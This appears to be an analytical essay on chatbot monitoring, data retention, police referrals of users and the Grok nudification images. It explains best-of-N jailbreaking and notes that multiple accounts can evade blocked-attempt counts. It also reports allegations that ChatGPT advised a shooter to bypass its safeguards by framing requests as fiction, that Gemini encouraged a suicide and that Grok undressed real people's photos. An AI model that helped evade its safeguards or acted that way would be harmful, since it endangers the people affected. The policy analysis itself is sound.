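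Chatbot companies also share some information without a court order. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their websites sent elsewhere. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identifier. Three of the smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. Private chat modes greatly reduced the tracking.

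This sharing serves advertising, analytics and customer support rather than misuse prevention, so a legislature could forbid much of it without weakening any safeguard. Users also seem poorly informed about the risks from courts and police. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports a DuckDuckGo survey in which 75% of respondents did not know, or were unsure, that law enforcement can subpoena chatbot conversations. It is hard to argue that people accept monitoring by continuing to use a chatbot if they don't know who could read the results.

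### Monitoring customers who want nothing kept

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its most capable models, including customers whose contracts promised zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule partly by citing attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work.

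A stateless filter, which keeps no record of earlier requests, struggles to stop a user who keeps rewording a blocked request. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the provider suspends the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. The provider needs to keep only a running count of blocked requests, not their text, though an attacker with many accounts could evade the count.

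To detect other attacks, the provider has to remember more than a number. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A filter might have no reason to block either request, so the count would stay at zero.

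Anthropic has tried to limit who sees the retained data. By default, none of its staff can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after software flags it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses still declined to use the new model, Claude Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. Retention can therefore reduce legitimate use even if no one misuses the data.

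Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor such customers without holding their conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that read OpenAI's technical guide, describes how it works:

1. A safety classifier picks out an interaction, or the system selects one as part of a sample.
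2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they must stay for 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related records together. If they find a risk, OpenAI's staff see the type of activity and its severity, but not the text.

The customer gets a fuller alert and can send OpenAI evidence to appeal. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is similar. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic, and the alerts go to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the filters that act during a conversation still apply.

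"Zero retention" in these schemes means that the provider does not hold the record, but a record can still exist. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says that, in general, a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that even if a company's employees cannot see the data, its software has to decrypt the text to scan it. When that comparison appeared in August, neither company had explained the decryption step in detail, published an independent audit, or addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers. OpenAI has since released a technical paper.

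The design suits a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the culprit. It works much less well when the company itself is fraudulent, since the alert would go to the people committing the fraud. OpenAI's version handles this case better in principle, because OpenAI also receives the category and severity and can act on them. But it would have to suspend a customer without having seen what the customer wrote, and an honest customer might have to disclose confidential text to show it had done nothing wrong.

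OpenAI's zero-retention terms exclude its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic's exclude Claude's consumer plans. The strongest privacy protections go to businesses with lawyers and bargaining power, while someone asking how to leave a violent partner has to rely on the ordinary deletion rules.

### Verified access

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. Only approved organisations can use Mythos.

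The split began in June with the first versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a less capable model. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Working with the US government, Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure.

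With this kind of verification, Anthropic judges the purpose of an organisation instead of the purpose of each request. A security team at an approved power company doesn't have to show with every prompt that it is testing its own network. Anthropic has to investigate a limited number of organisations instead of millions of individuals. As with Wybitul's credentials, an honest researcher without an institution is excluded and gets Fable and the weaker answers.

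Verification has not replaced monitoring. Mythos users also have to accept 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise, and the temporary exemption that Anthropic offers to eligible customers covers Fable but not Mythos. This makes sense as a safety measure because, with fewer requests blocked in advance, the logs are one of the few remaining ways to find a dishonest employee in an honest organisation. But it also means that the most thoroughly verified users are among the most closely monitored.

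OpenAI's nearest equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity to get help with security work that OpenAI's safeguards might otherwise restrict, and companies can apply for whole teams. Admitting individuals is fairer to freelancers than Anthropic's approach, but it requires OpenAI to collect personal details from each person.

### Ways to see less

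Providers can also analyse conversations in groups. Clifford points out that software can report high-level patterns of misuse without staff examining anyone's data. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model notes the subject of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. The model then describes each group without identifying details, and the system discards groups that are too small. Staff might learn that many accounts are writing messages posing as banks without reading any of the messages. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

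Clio misses lone offenders, such as a single poisoner, because it discards small groups to protect privacy. Software still has to read the conversations. To ban a spam network, Anthropic has to trace the group back to particular accounts, which turns the analysis into account-level monitoring. Clio is better suited to learning which kinds of misuse are common, so that the company can design a filter for them.

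Sealed hardware protects the conversation from the company's own staff. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a part of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. In a step called remote attestation, the chip also signs a fingerprint of the program, and the user's device sends nothing unless the fingerprint matches a version open to outside inspection. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on this, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can support strong safeguards without making human access routine, and that they give firmer guarantees than a written policy.

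He also lists the difficulties. If the system bans an innocent user, nobody at the company can reread the conversation to see what went wrong unless the user supplies it. Investigators face the same obstacle after an attack. Each improvement to a classifier changes the program's fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the new version before users can trust it. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

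Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for trusted hardware, because it allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. A server can combine the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 to produce the encrypted form of 7 without decrypting any of them. A language model is mostly a long series of additions and multiplications, so in principle it could answer a prompt that is never decrypted on the server. A filter could likewise compute an encrypted verdict *v*, equal to 1 for a permitted request and 0 for a forbidden one, and the server would multiply the answer by *v*. A user who asked for something forbidden would decrypt a string of zeros, and the provider would not know that it had refused.

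The method's main drawback is that calculations on encrypted data are far slower than ordinary ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the method among its retention options. A provider that cannot see its own refusals also can't tell that someone has tried 200 variations of the same prompt. The method therefore works much better for the photograph, where one check is enough, than against a persistent attacker.

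A model that runs on the user's own device sends nothing to anyone, so there is no archive for a court to demand. The provider gives up every control except those it trained into the model, and the device's owner can remove even those. A phone or laptop also can't run the largest models.

### Holding users responsible requires records

Opponents of built-in controls often argue both that the user should answer for misuse and that the provider should not watch its users. These arguments conflict, because punishing misuse requires evidence. To punish someone who used an AI model to undress a colleague in a photograph, a court has to know, perhaps months later, who made the request and what the model produced. Nobody can predict which user a victim will accuse, so the provider would have to keep records for every user to be sure of having that evidence.

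The hypothetical provider from the earlier example handles 1,000,000 legitimate requests and 100 misuses a year. If victims have two years to sue, the provider must keep about 2,000,000 legitimate requests, each tied to a person, to be able to identify everyone behind the 200 misuses. A filter would check the same requests without storing them. If it stopped 60 of the 100 misuses each year, no one would need records of those 60, because they would have no victims. Victims of the other 40 would still want records, so the filter would reduce the need for records but not eliminate it.

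Current retention periods are too short for this kind of accountability. If a victim discovers the picture after three months, the provider may have deleted the request long ago, unless software flagged it or the user kept it in his history. Anyone who wants to rely on punishing users would have to ask companies to keep more records than they do now.

Defenders of user responsibility can reply that evidence often exists elsewhere, for instance on the user's own device. That helps when the police already have a suspect, but not when the creator of a fake image is anonymous. A better reply is that the provider could hide an account code in each image. It would then need a register of accounts but no archive of requests, and only someone who had the harmful image could start a trace. However, the provider would still have to know who its users are, and, like the yellow dots from colour printers,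 the code would appear on every harmless image too. Otherwise, defenders must accept that many offenders will escape. This is consistent with opposing surveillance, but it means the colleague can't find the person she has a right to sue.

Responsibility can also pass to an organisation between the provider and the user. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules, which they can hardly do without some monitoring of their own. Gogia describes the investigative burden as having moved rather than disappeared. Business versions of ChatGPT and Claude can let administrators see employees' chats and files, depending on the service, according to Tech Times UK, which cites the Washington Post. An employee who asks a chatbot about depression may mind her manager reading the chat more than she would mind a stranger at OpenAI reading it.

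A filter that keeps no records can't resolve the case of the bank email. Without records from the AI provider, mail services have to stop the fraud, which they do by scanning everyone's incoming messages. This is also monitoring, but it serves the person whose mail is scanned, and the mail service already has the message and the sender's address. The AI provider would have to start recording its customers' writing, and it would still know less about whether the sender is really the bank.

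## When monitoring finds a threat: reporting users to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI found that a ChatGPT user in British Columbia had been writing about gun violence. It closed her account and told nobody outside the company. A provider that learns of misuse ought to stop helping the user, and OpenAI did that. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should also have called the police, because a report gives a user's private messages to people who can arrest her.

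American law left the decision to OpenAI. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute written for email, generally bars providers from giving the police a customer's messages without legal process. It may or may not cover chatbots. Its emergency exception allows, but does not require, disclosure when the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury makes it necessary without delay. Federal law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but does not require them to report a threat to shoot people.

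### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

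The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, adds in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that some of them wanted to, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. OpenAI defended itself by arguing that referring users to the police too often also does harm, since a young person may be distressed when officers arrive unannounced.

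On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. Police said she also injured about 25 people, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. After the attack, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information about her. When her name became public, the company discovered she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

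More monitoring of the first account would not have helped, because software had already flagged it and people had read it. Cheon and colleagues observe that the deciding factor was OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. OpenAI failed to detect the second account, which shows that a ban achieves little against someone who can register again.

### OpenAI's new criteria

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. In the letter that followed, O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its criteria over the previous months. It could now refer a user who had not mentioned the target, means or timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts helped it assess difficult cases. She wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to report the account it banned in June 2025. This claim is hard to evaluate because the company already knew how the case had ended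 when it applied the criteria.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its software. It published the looser criteria in an April 2026 notice, which also says that a few serious cases go from the first human review to a deeper investigation. That investigation rates the risk using "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The German broadcaster DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

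With the looser criteria, OpenAI should miss fewer attackers, but it will also report more people who would never have hurt anyone. Cheon and colleagues warn that the company may end up reporting users for what they might do instead of for plans they have revealed. Some OpenAI staff apparently worry more about the attackers it misses. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) refers to a Wall Street Journal report that employees had raised alarms about the company's failures to report violence.

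### Suits over what OpenAI did not report

By September 2026 survivors and families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed the newest suits on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation. On 21 September British Columbia itself sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

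Three days later, The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) described an article in the American magazine Mother Jones, which reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources. British Columbia's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

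In November OpenAI asked a judge to throw out the lawsuits and keep the chats sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI lost its bid to keep the chats secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). On 8 December, *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) described new court filings that quote the chats and allege that OpenAI did not alert the authorities to the shooter's plans despite internal warnings.

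These allegations are unproven, and they conflict with OpenAI's account that its reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. The claim that OpenAI should have called the police depends on what those reviewers read in June 2025. Van Rootselaar's later messages, sent from an account the company hadn't connected to her, may show that ChatGPT helped her, but they can't show what the staff knew.

The First Amendment defence resembles Tone's argument about books and strangers, and it fits the claims about what ChatGPT wrote. It is less relevant to the claim that employees knew of a danger and kept quiet, which would be the same even if ChatGPT had refused every request. British Columbia's difficulty is showing that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. Eight months beforehand, the police might have removed weapons from the house or got her into treatment, but they might also have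 found no grounds to do anything about a teenager who wrote violent stories.

A suit against Google also relies on ignored warnings. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself so that the son and the chatbot could "be together". According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it. If plaintiffs can use each flag as evidence, a company that monitors carefully but rarely acts may fare worse in court than one that monitors less.

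### The Florida arrest and other reports

Anthropic made the opposite choice in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) summarises the arrest report. On 26 September, a woman aged 30 in the Florida city of Bonita Springs wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she mentioned getting a new gun and wrote of a "last chance". Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them because they were so severe, and the company told the police.

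Deputies detained her at home without incident. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the authorities charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. The charge is not a conviction. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used the AI like a diary. The sequence of events rests on the arrest report, because Anthropic had not confirmed how it handled her conversation when the arrest became public.

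Anthropic had reported another user six weeks earlier. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the San Francisco Standard's account, which drew on a police report. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned him, and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He told the newspaper he had been joking. By 4 September nobody had arrested or charged him.

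Anthropic's delay of more than three days is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Either the company thought the man might attack at any moment and acted slowly, or it thought the danger could wait over a weekend, in which case the threat was not obviously imminent. Because the threat was against its own staff, Anthropic had good reason to be cautious but was poorly placed to judge impartially how seriously to take him.

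Zman Israel's commentary *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026) describes an Israeli case in which prosecutors indicted a 41-year-old man from Katzrin after an AI company reported him. They allege that during a dispute with his wife over divorce and property, he wrote to Claude about killing her or depriving her of her freedom. The alleged threat concerned one identifiable woman, who could be warned.

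### When a report is justified

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues published the most systematic attempt to say when a company may report a user. Their theory, contextual integrity, relies on the norms of the setting where information was shared. Chatbots don't have settled norms yet, so the researchers choose a baseline in which the company uses a conversation only to produce answers and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this baseline is a moral choice, not something they learned by asking users.

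They then follow a conversation through five stages:

1. Conversation: the user writes to the model.
2. Detection: software looks for danger and flags the exchange.
3. Review: an employee reads it and decides whether to report it.
4. Referral: the police receive the text, perhaps with details of the account.
5. Subsequent use: prosecutors and courts use it.

Each stage changes who has the information or what they want it for. A single step can look small even when the conversation has ended up far from where it began. The Florida woman wrote in what she regarded as a diary, and her words became the basis of a felony charge. Cheon and colleagues therefore ask for a separate justification at each stage, so a good reason to send her messages to the sheriff is not automatically a good reason to prosecute her for writing them.

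Their eight criteria come mostly from American rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: the emergency-disclosure rule, federal medical privacy rules, and California's law on psychotherapists. A referral that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions if the company published them beforehand, and a "recommended" one only adds protection.

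To see how much companies disclose, they read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

| Criterion | Strength | What the documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such harm |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI requires it |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
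| A human decision based on facts, with the deciding facts published beforehand | Required | Only OpenAI says that people decide, and no company publishes the deciding facts |
| Suitable recipient, with self-harm cases kept from the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI limits police referrals to risks to others |
| Minimum information | Required | Only Microsoft says that it limits the amount |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed, because legislatures would have to create it |
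| Notice of the rules beforehand, and notification of the user afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes both its procedure and its criteria, and no company says that it tells users afterwards |

OpenAI has the best policy on police referrals, but only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy. The notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, while the privacy policy, updated later, still allows the company to share conversations with governments to protect rights and property. Cheon and colleagues assumed that the specific notice prevails over the general policy. If the general policy prevails instead, no company has narrowed its referrals. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose information to prevent serious harm to any person or to property, and its terms of service leave the decision to its "sole discretion".

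The study covers only what companies publish. Some companies may ignore their own precise rules, and a company with vague rules may still refer users sparingly and carefully. The scoring also required interpretation, and the three authors who did it all agreed on 41 of 48 points. Even if every company behaves well, the missing information is a problem because users can't predict what will get their words reported to the police, and no one can argue that the company broke its own rules.

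That uncertainty may affect users who pose no danger. Cheon and colleagues cite research finding that, after Edward Snowden disclosed American government surveillance, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell and people made fewer searches they thought might interest the government. Someone who needs to talk about violent thoughts could similarly avoid raising them with a chatbot, although the comparison is indirect.

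The criteria separate the four cases fairly clearly. According to the arrest report, the Florida messages involved serious harm, a target, a weapon and some urgency. The San Francisco threat named a victim and a rifle. The Katzrin messages, if the indictment is accurate, concerned an identifiable woman. The Tumbler Ridge conversations are the doubtful case, because OpenAI says its reviewers found no imminent plan.

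Cheon and colleagues would allow an exception in such a case if the conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon or scouting a location, and a person has confirmed that the user intends an attack and could carry it out. OpenAI's new criteria are looser, because they can apply to a user who hasn't mentioned any means of attack. Whether the exception would have covered Van Rootselaar depends on what her chats contained before June 2025.

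One proposal would have a judge review a referred conversation before prosecutors could use it to punish the user for the words themselves. The idea comes from a federal law that restricts the use of addiction-treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime in the usual way. Some threat laws were written for threats that reached another person or could have, so a court may have to decide whether they cover threats typed to a machine.

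### A therapist's duty

If companies are allowed but not required to report threats, one way to create a duty is to borrow one from medicine. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), by a law professor, proposes adapting *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of California's highest court. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his clinicians that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided that he should be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. He killed her, and her parents sued.

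The court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim. In California, therapists now satisfy this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty of this kind and 17 that only permit a therapist to break confidence. Courts developed much of this law, so a judge could extend it to AI without waiting for a legislature. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, finds that argument plausible for AI programs that provide psychotherapy, and asks whether other devices might then have to report their owners.

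The analogy is appealing because in both cases someone learns from a private conversation about a danger the potential victim doesn't know of. But a therapist has met the patient, can ask follow-up questions and is trained to assess risk, and Lior concedes that even therapists predict violence poorly. A reviewer at an AI company sees only text from a stranger. There may be far more of it than any therapist would hear, and it may include things people would hide from a doctor, but a novelist's notes can look like a killer's plans.

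Confidentiality differs too, though Lior thinks this helps her case. Under *Tarasoff*, therapists must break a professional duty of secrecy. AI companies have no such duty, so she reasons that requiring them to speak should be easier. She is right about the law, but her justification is uncomfortable because it uses the weak privacy of chatbot users as a reason to weaken it further. Stronger protection for chatbot conversations would not necessarily rule out requiring companies to speak. According to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), OpenAI's founder has suggested that AI conversations might have confidentiality like a therapist's, and the law professor Ryan Calo replied that such confidentiality does not necessarily cover pending harm.

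The largest difference is scale. A therapist with a few dozen patients may face a *Tarasoff* decision once or twice in a career, and a mistake affects one person. An AI company has hundreds of millions of users, among whom violent talk is common and violent attacks are very rare, so most of the people its software flags will be harmless. A duty that covered every threat a company should have noticed would push it to read more conversations and to report anyone it might later be sued for not reporting.

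In a later article for Fortune, Lior (2026) answers by keeping the duty narrow. It would apply only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats. A company would not have to search for anything it wasn't already looking for. But as with other duties that depend on knowledge, it could respond by looking less. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as a defence. That seems likely if a company switches off a working detector, but less likely if it never builds one.

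A narrow duty of this kind would require companies to report threats like those in Florida and San Francisco. It would apply less clearly to Tumbler Ridge, the case that inspired the proposal. Software flagged the account and people reviewed it, so the first two conditions were met. But the original *Tarasoff* rule also requires a reasonably identifiable victim, and there may not be one when a user describes shootings without naming a place or a person. To apply the duty without such a victim, a court would have to rely on foreseeability instead, as some later decisions did, and the duty would then cover far more users.

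A company could also report a threat correctly and the victim could still die. In the Tarasoff case, clinicians alerted the police, but the police let the man go and he later killed her. How well a duty to report works therefore depends on what officers do with a warning, and an AI company that sends them many weak reports will make it harder for them to recognise a strong one.

### Two readings of the same cases

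People who want companies to report more argue that Tumbler Ridge shows the harm of setting the reporting threshold too high. OpenAI had the technology to find a dangerous user, employees who read her words, and reportedly some who wanted to call the police. It judged her dangerous enough to ban, but the ban protected only its own service. A police visit would have caused her some distress, but even a modest chance of preventing eight deaths would have justified it. On this view, the system worked in Florida, where deputies visited a woman who had written of a gun and a target, and nobody was hurt.

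Critics of reporting answer that people now judge the Tumbler Ridge chats with hindsight. In June 2025 the reviewers saw a user writing about gun violence, and they have presumably seen many others do the same who never shot anyone. To catch her, the company would have had to report those users too. Futurism collected objections that armed officers may make a mental-health crisis worse and that someone could pose as an enemy and type threats to send the police to that enemy's home. In the Florida case, critics object that a woman faces a felony charge for something she thought she was writing in private, whether or not she would ever have acted on it.

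Both readings of the Florida arrest are partly right. Deputies who checked on the woman could prevent an attack, but prosecutors who charged her punished her for what she wrote. Someone can support the check and oppose the charge. On the facts in the arrest report, Anthropic had good reason to tell the police, since staying silent would have risked the lives of the people in that office, but that does not show that she deserves a conviction.

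The Tumbler Ridge case, terrible as it was, gives limited guidance on when to report users to the police. If the filings show that reviewers read something like a plan, OpenAI's decision was indefensible even under its old criteria. If they read only violent fantasies, the case supports looser criteria only if those criteria can identify people like Van Rootselaar without also flagging a large number of harmless users, which a single case can't show.

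### What the missing numbers would show

When a reported user never shoots anyone, the police may have prevented an attack or the user may never have meant the threat, so individual success stories prove little. To judge a company's threshold for reporting users, outsiders would need to know how many it reports and what the police find. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for January to June 2026, including 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. It doesn't give the number of users OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative, although O'Leary had promised transparency about such reports in the letter.

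The number of reports alone would show how much the new criteria changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI reported 200 users a year under its old criteria and the police found real preparations for violence in 10 cases. Under the looser criteria, it reports 1,000 users and the police find preparations in 14 cases. The share of reports that uncover preparations falls from 5% to 1.4%. But the change should be judged by the 800 additional reports, which found only 4 more dangerous people, or one in 200. Some people would accept 199 needless police visits to find one potential killer and others would not, but at present neither side knows whether the true figure is closer to one in 5 or one in 5,000.

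Misses are harder to count, because a company can't know about attackers it never noticed. But after each serious attack, it can check whether the attacker had an account, whether software flagged the account and what the reviewers decided. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account this way. If OpenAI published the results of such checks for every attack, including those where the account contained nothing alarming, people could see how often attackers' chatbot conversations contain any warning.

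The accuracy of reports to the police would be better measured by whether officers found a weapon, a plan or some other step towards violence than by counting arrests. In Florida the written threat was itself the alleged crime, so the police could make an arrest whether or not the woman was dangerous. The police would have to share what they found with the company or an independent auditor, who could publish totals without identifying anyone.

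## The Grok images and Minnesota's nudification ban

The images that Grok made on X in the winter of 2025–26 required much less guesswork than a violent conversation, where a reviewer has to guess what the writer will do next. Anyone could compare the original photograph with the edited one. Users were making requests like the one about the colleague's photograph on an enormous scale, and courts and legislatures have since had to decide whether only those users should be held responsible. Minnesota decided that the provider should pay too, even if it had tried to prevent the images.

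### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025, X, the social network that xAI then owned, made it easy for users to edit other people's posted pictures with Grok. Many users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent underwear. Grok's account posted the results in the same public threads, where the women and their followers could see them.

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced in 11 days, and classed 65% of the sample as photorealistic and sexualised. That scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the state's legislators received these figures before they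 voted.

The New York Times estimated more conservatively that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. The three estimates come to roughly 273,000, 200,000 and 161,000 images a day. They agree more closely than their totals suggest, because they cover different dates and define the images differently.

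The campaign group also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. That figure is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. None of the counts measures how many of the people were real or had agreed to the edit. Even if only one in ten of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not agreed, Grok would have made 300,000 such images in 11 days.

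### Who made and published them

Musk blamed the users. Replying to the post that compared Grok to a pen, he wrote that people who made illegal pictures with Grok would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

Even someone who accepts the pen comparison for other models has reason to doubt it here. The user wrote a sentence and pointed to a photograph already on X. Grok generated the body, and its account published the picture. A person who forges a nude image in Photoshop has to post it himself and risk losing his account. The Grok user still chose the victim and deserves blame for that, but xAI made the image, published it and ran the network that displayed it.

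xAI soon showed that it could change what Grok did. On 9 January it stopped Grok's account on X from making images for anyone but paying subscribers, although other people could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such images wherever they were illegal.

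The subscription rule made users easier to trace, since subscribers give payment details, but it also made the feature part of a paid product. The later rule could work as a stateless filter that also uses the user's location to apply the local block. The later rule did not work well at first. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the changes, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even when they told it that the people pictured did not consent.

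### Suits by the people in the pictures

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok kept making sexualised images of her after she complained, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there, so the early dispute was about which court should hear her case.

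The Minnesota Attorney General's Office lists several later suits. Five children brought a class action in California, alleging that people had used Grok to turn their photographs into child sexual abuse material. They amended their complaint in July 2026. Two Arkansas families sued that month over images of daughters under 15. A British member of Parliament who had criticised Musk also sued, over fake images of her being chloroformed in preparation for a sexual assault. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses on these and other claims.

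St. Clair alleges that Grok has a defective design, the theory that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues recommend for deepfakes. She has to show that a reasonable safeguard was missing, and xAI added one the day before she sued. American rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. She could still use xAI's change to show that the safeguard was feasible if xAI denied that it was.

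Foreseeability should be easier to prove. While preparing to go public, SpaceX warned investors that third parties "have in the past used" its AI technologies for improper purposes and might do so again.

St. Clair also claims that Grok is a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a road. A private plaintiff normally has to show that the nuisance harmed her in a special way. St. Clair can do that more easily than most people because the images showed her. Identifying the public right that xAI interfered with is harder. One candidate is the ability to post an ordinary photograph without strangers digitally undressing the person in it, but courts have often resisted extending nuisance law to harmful products.

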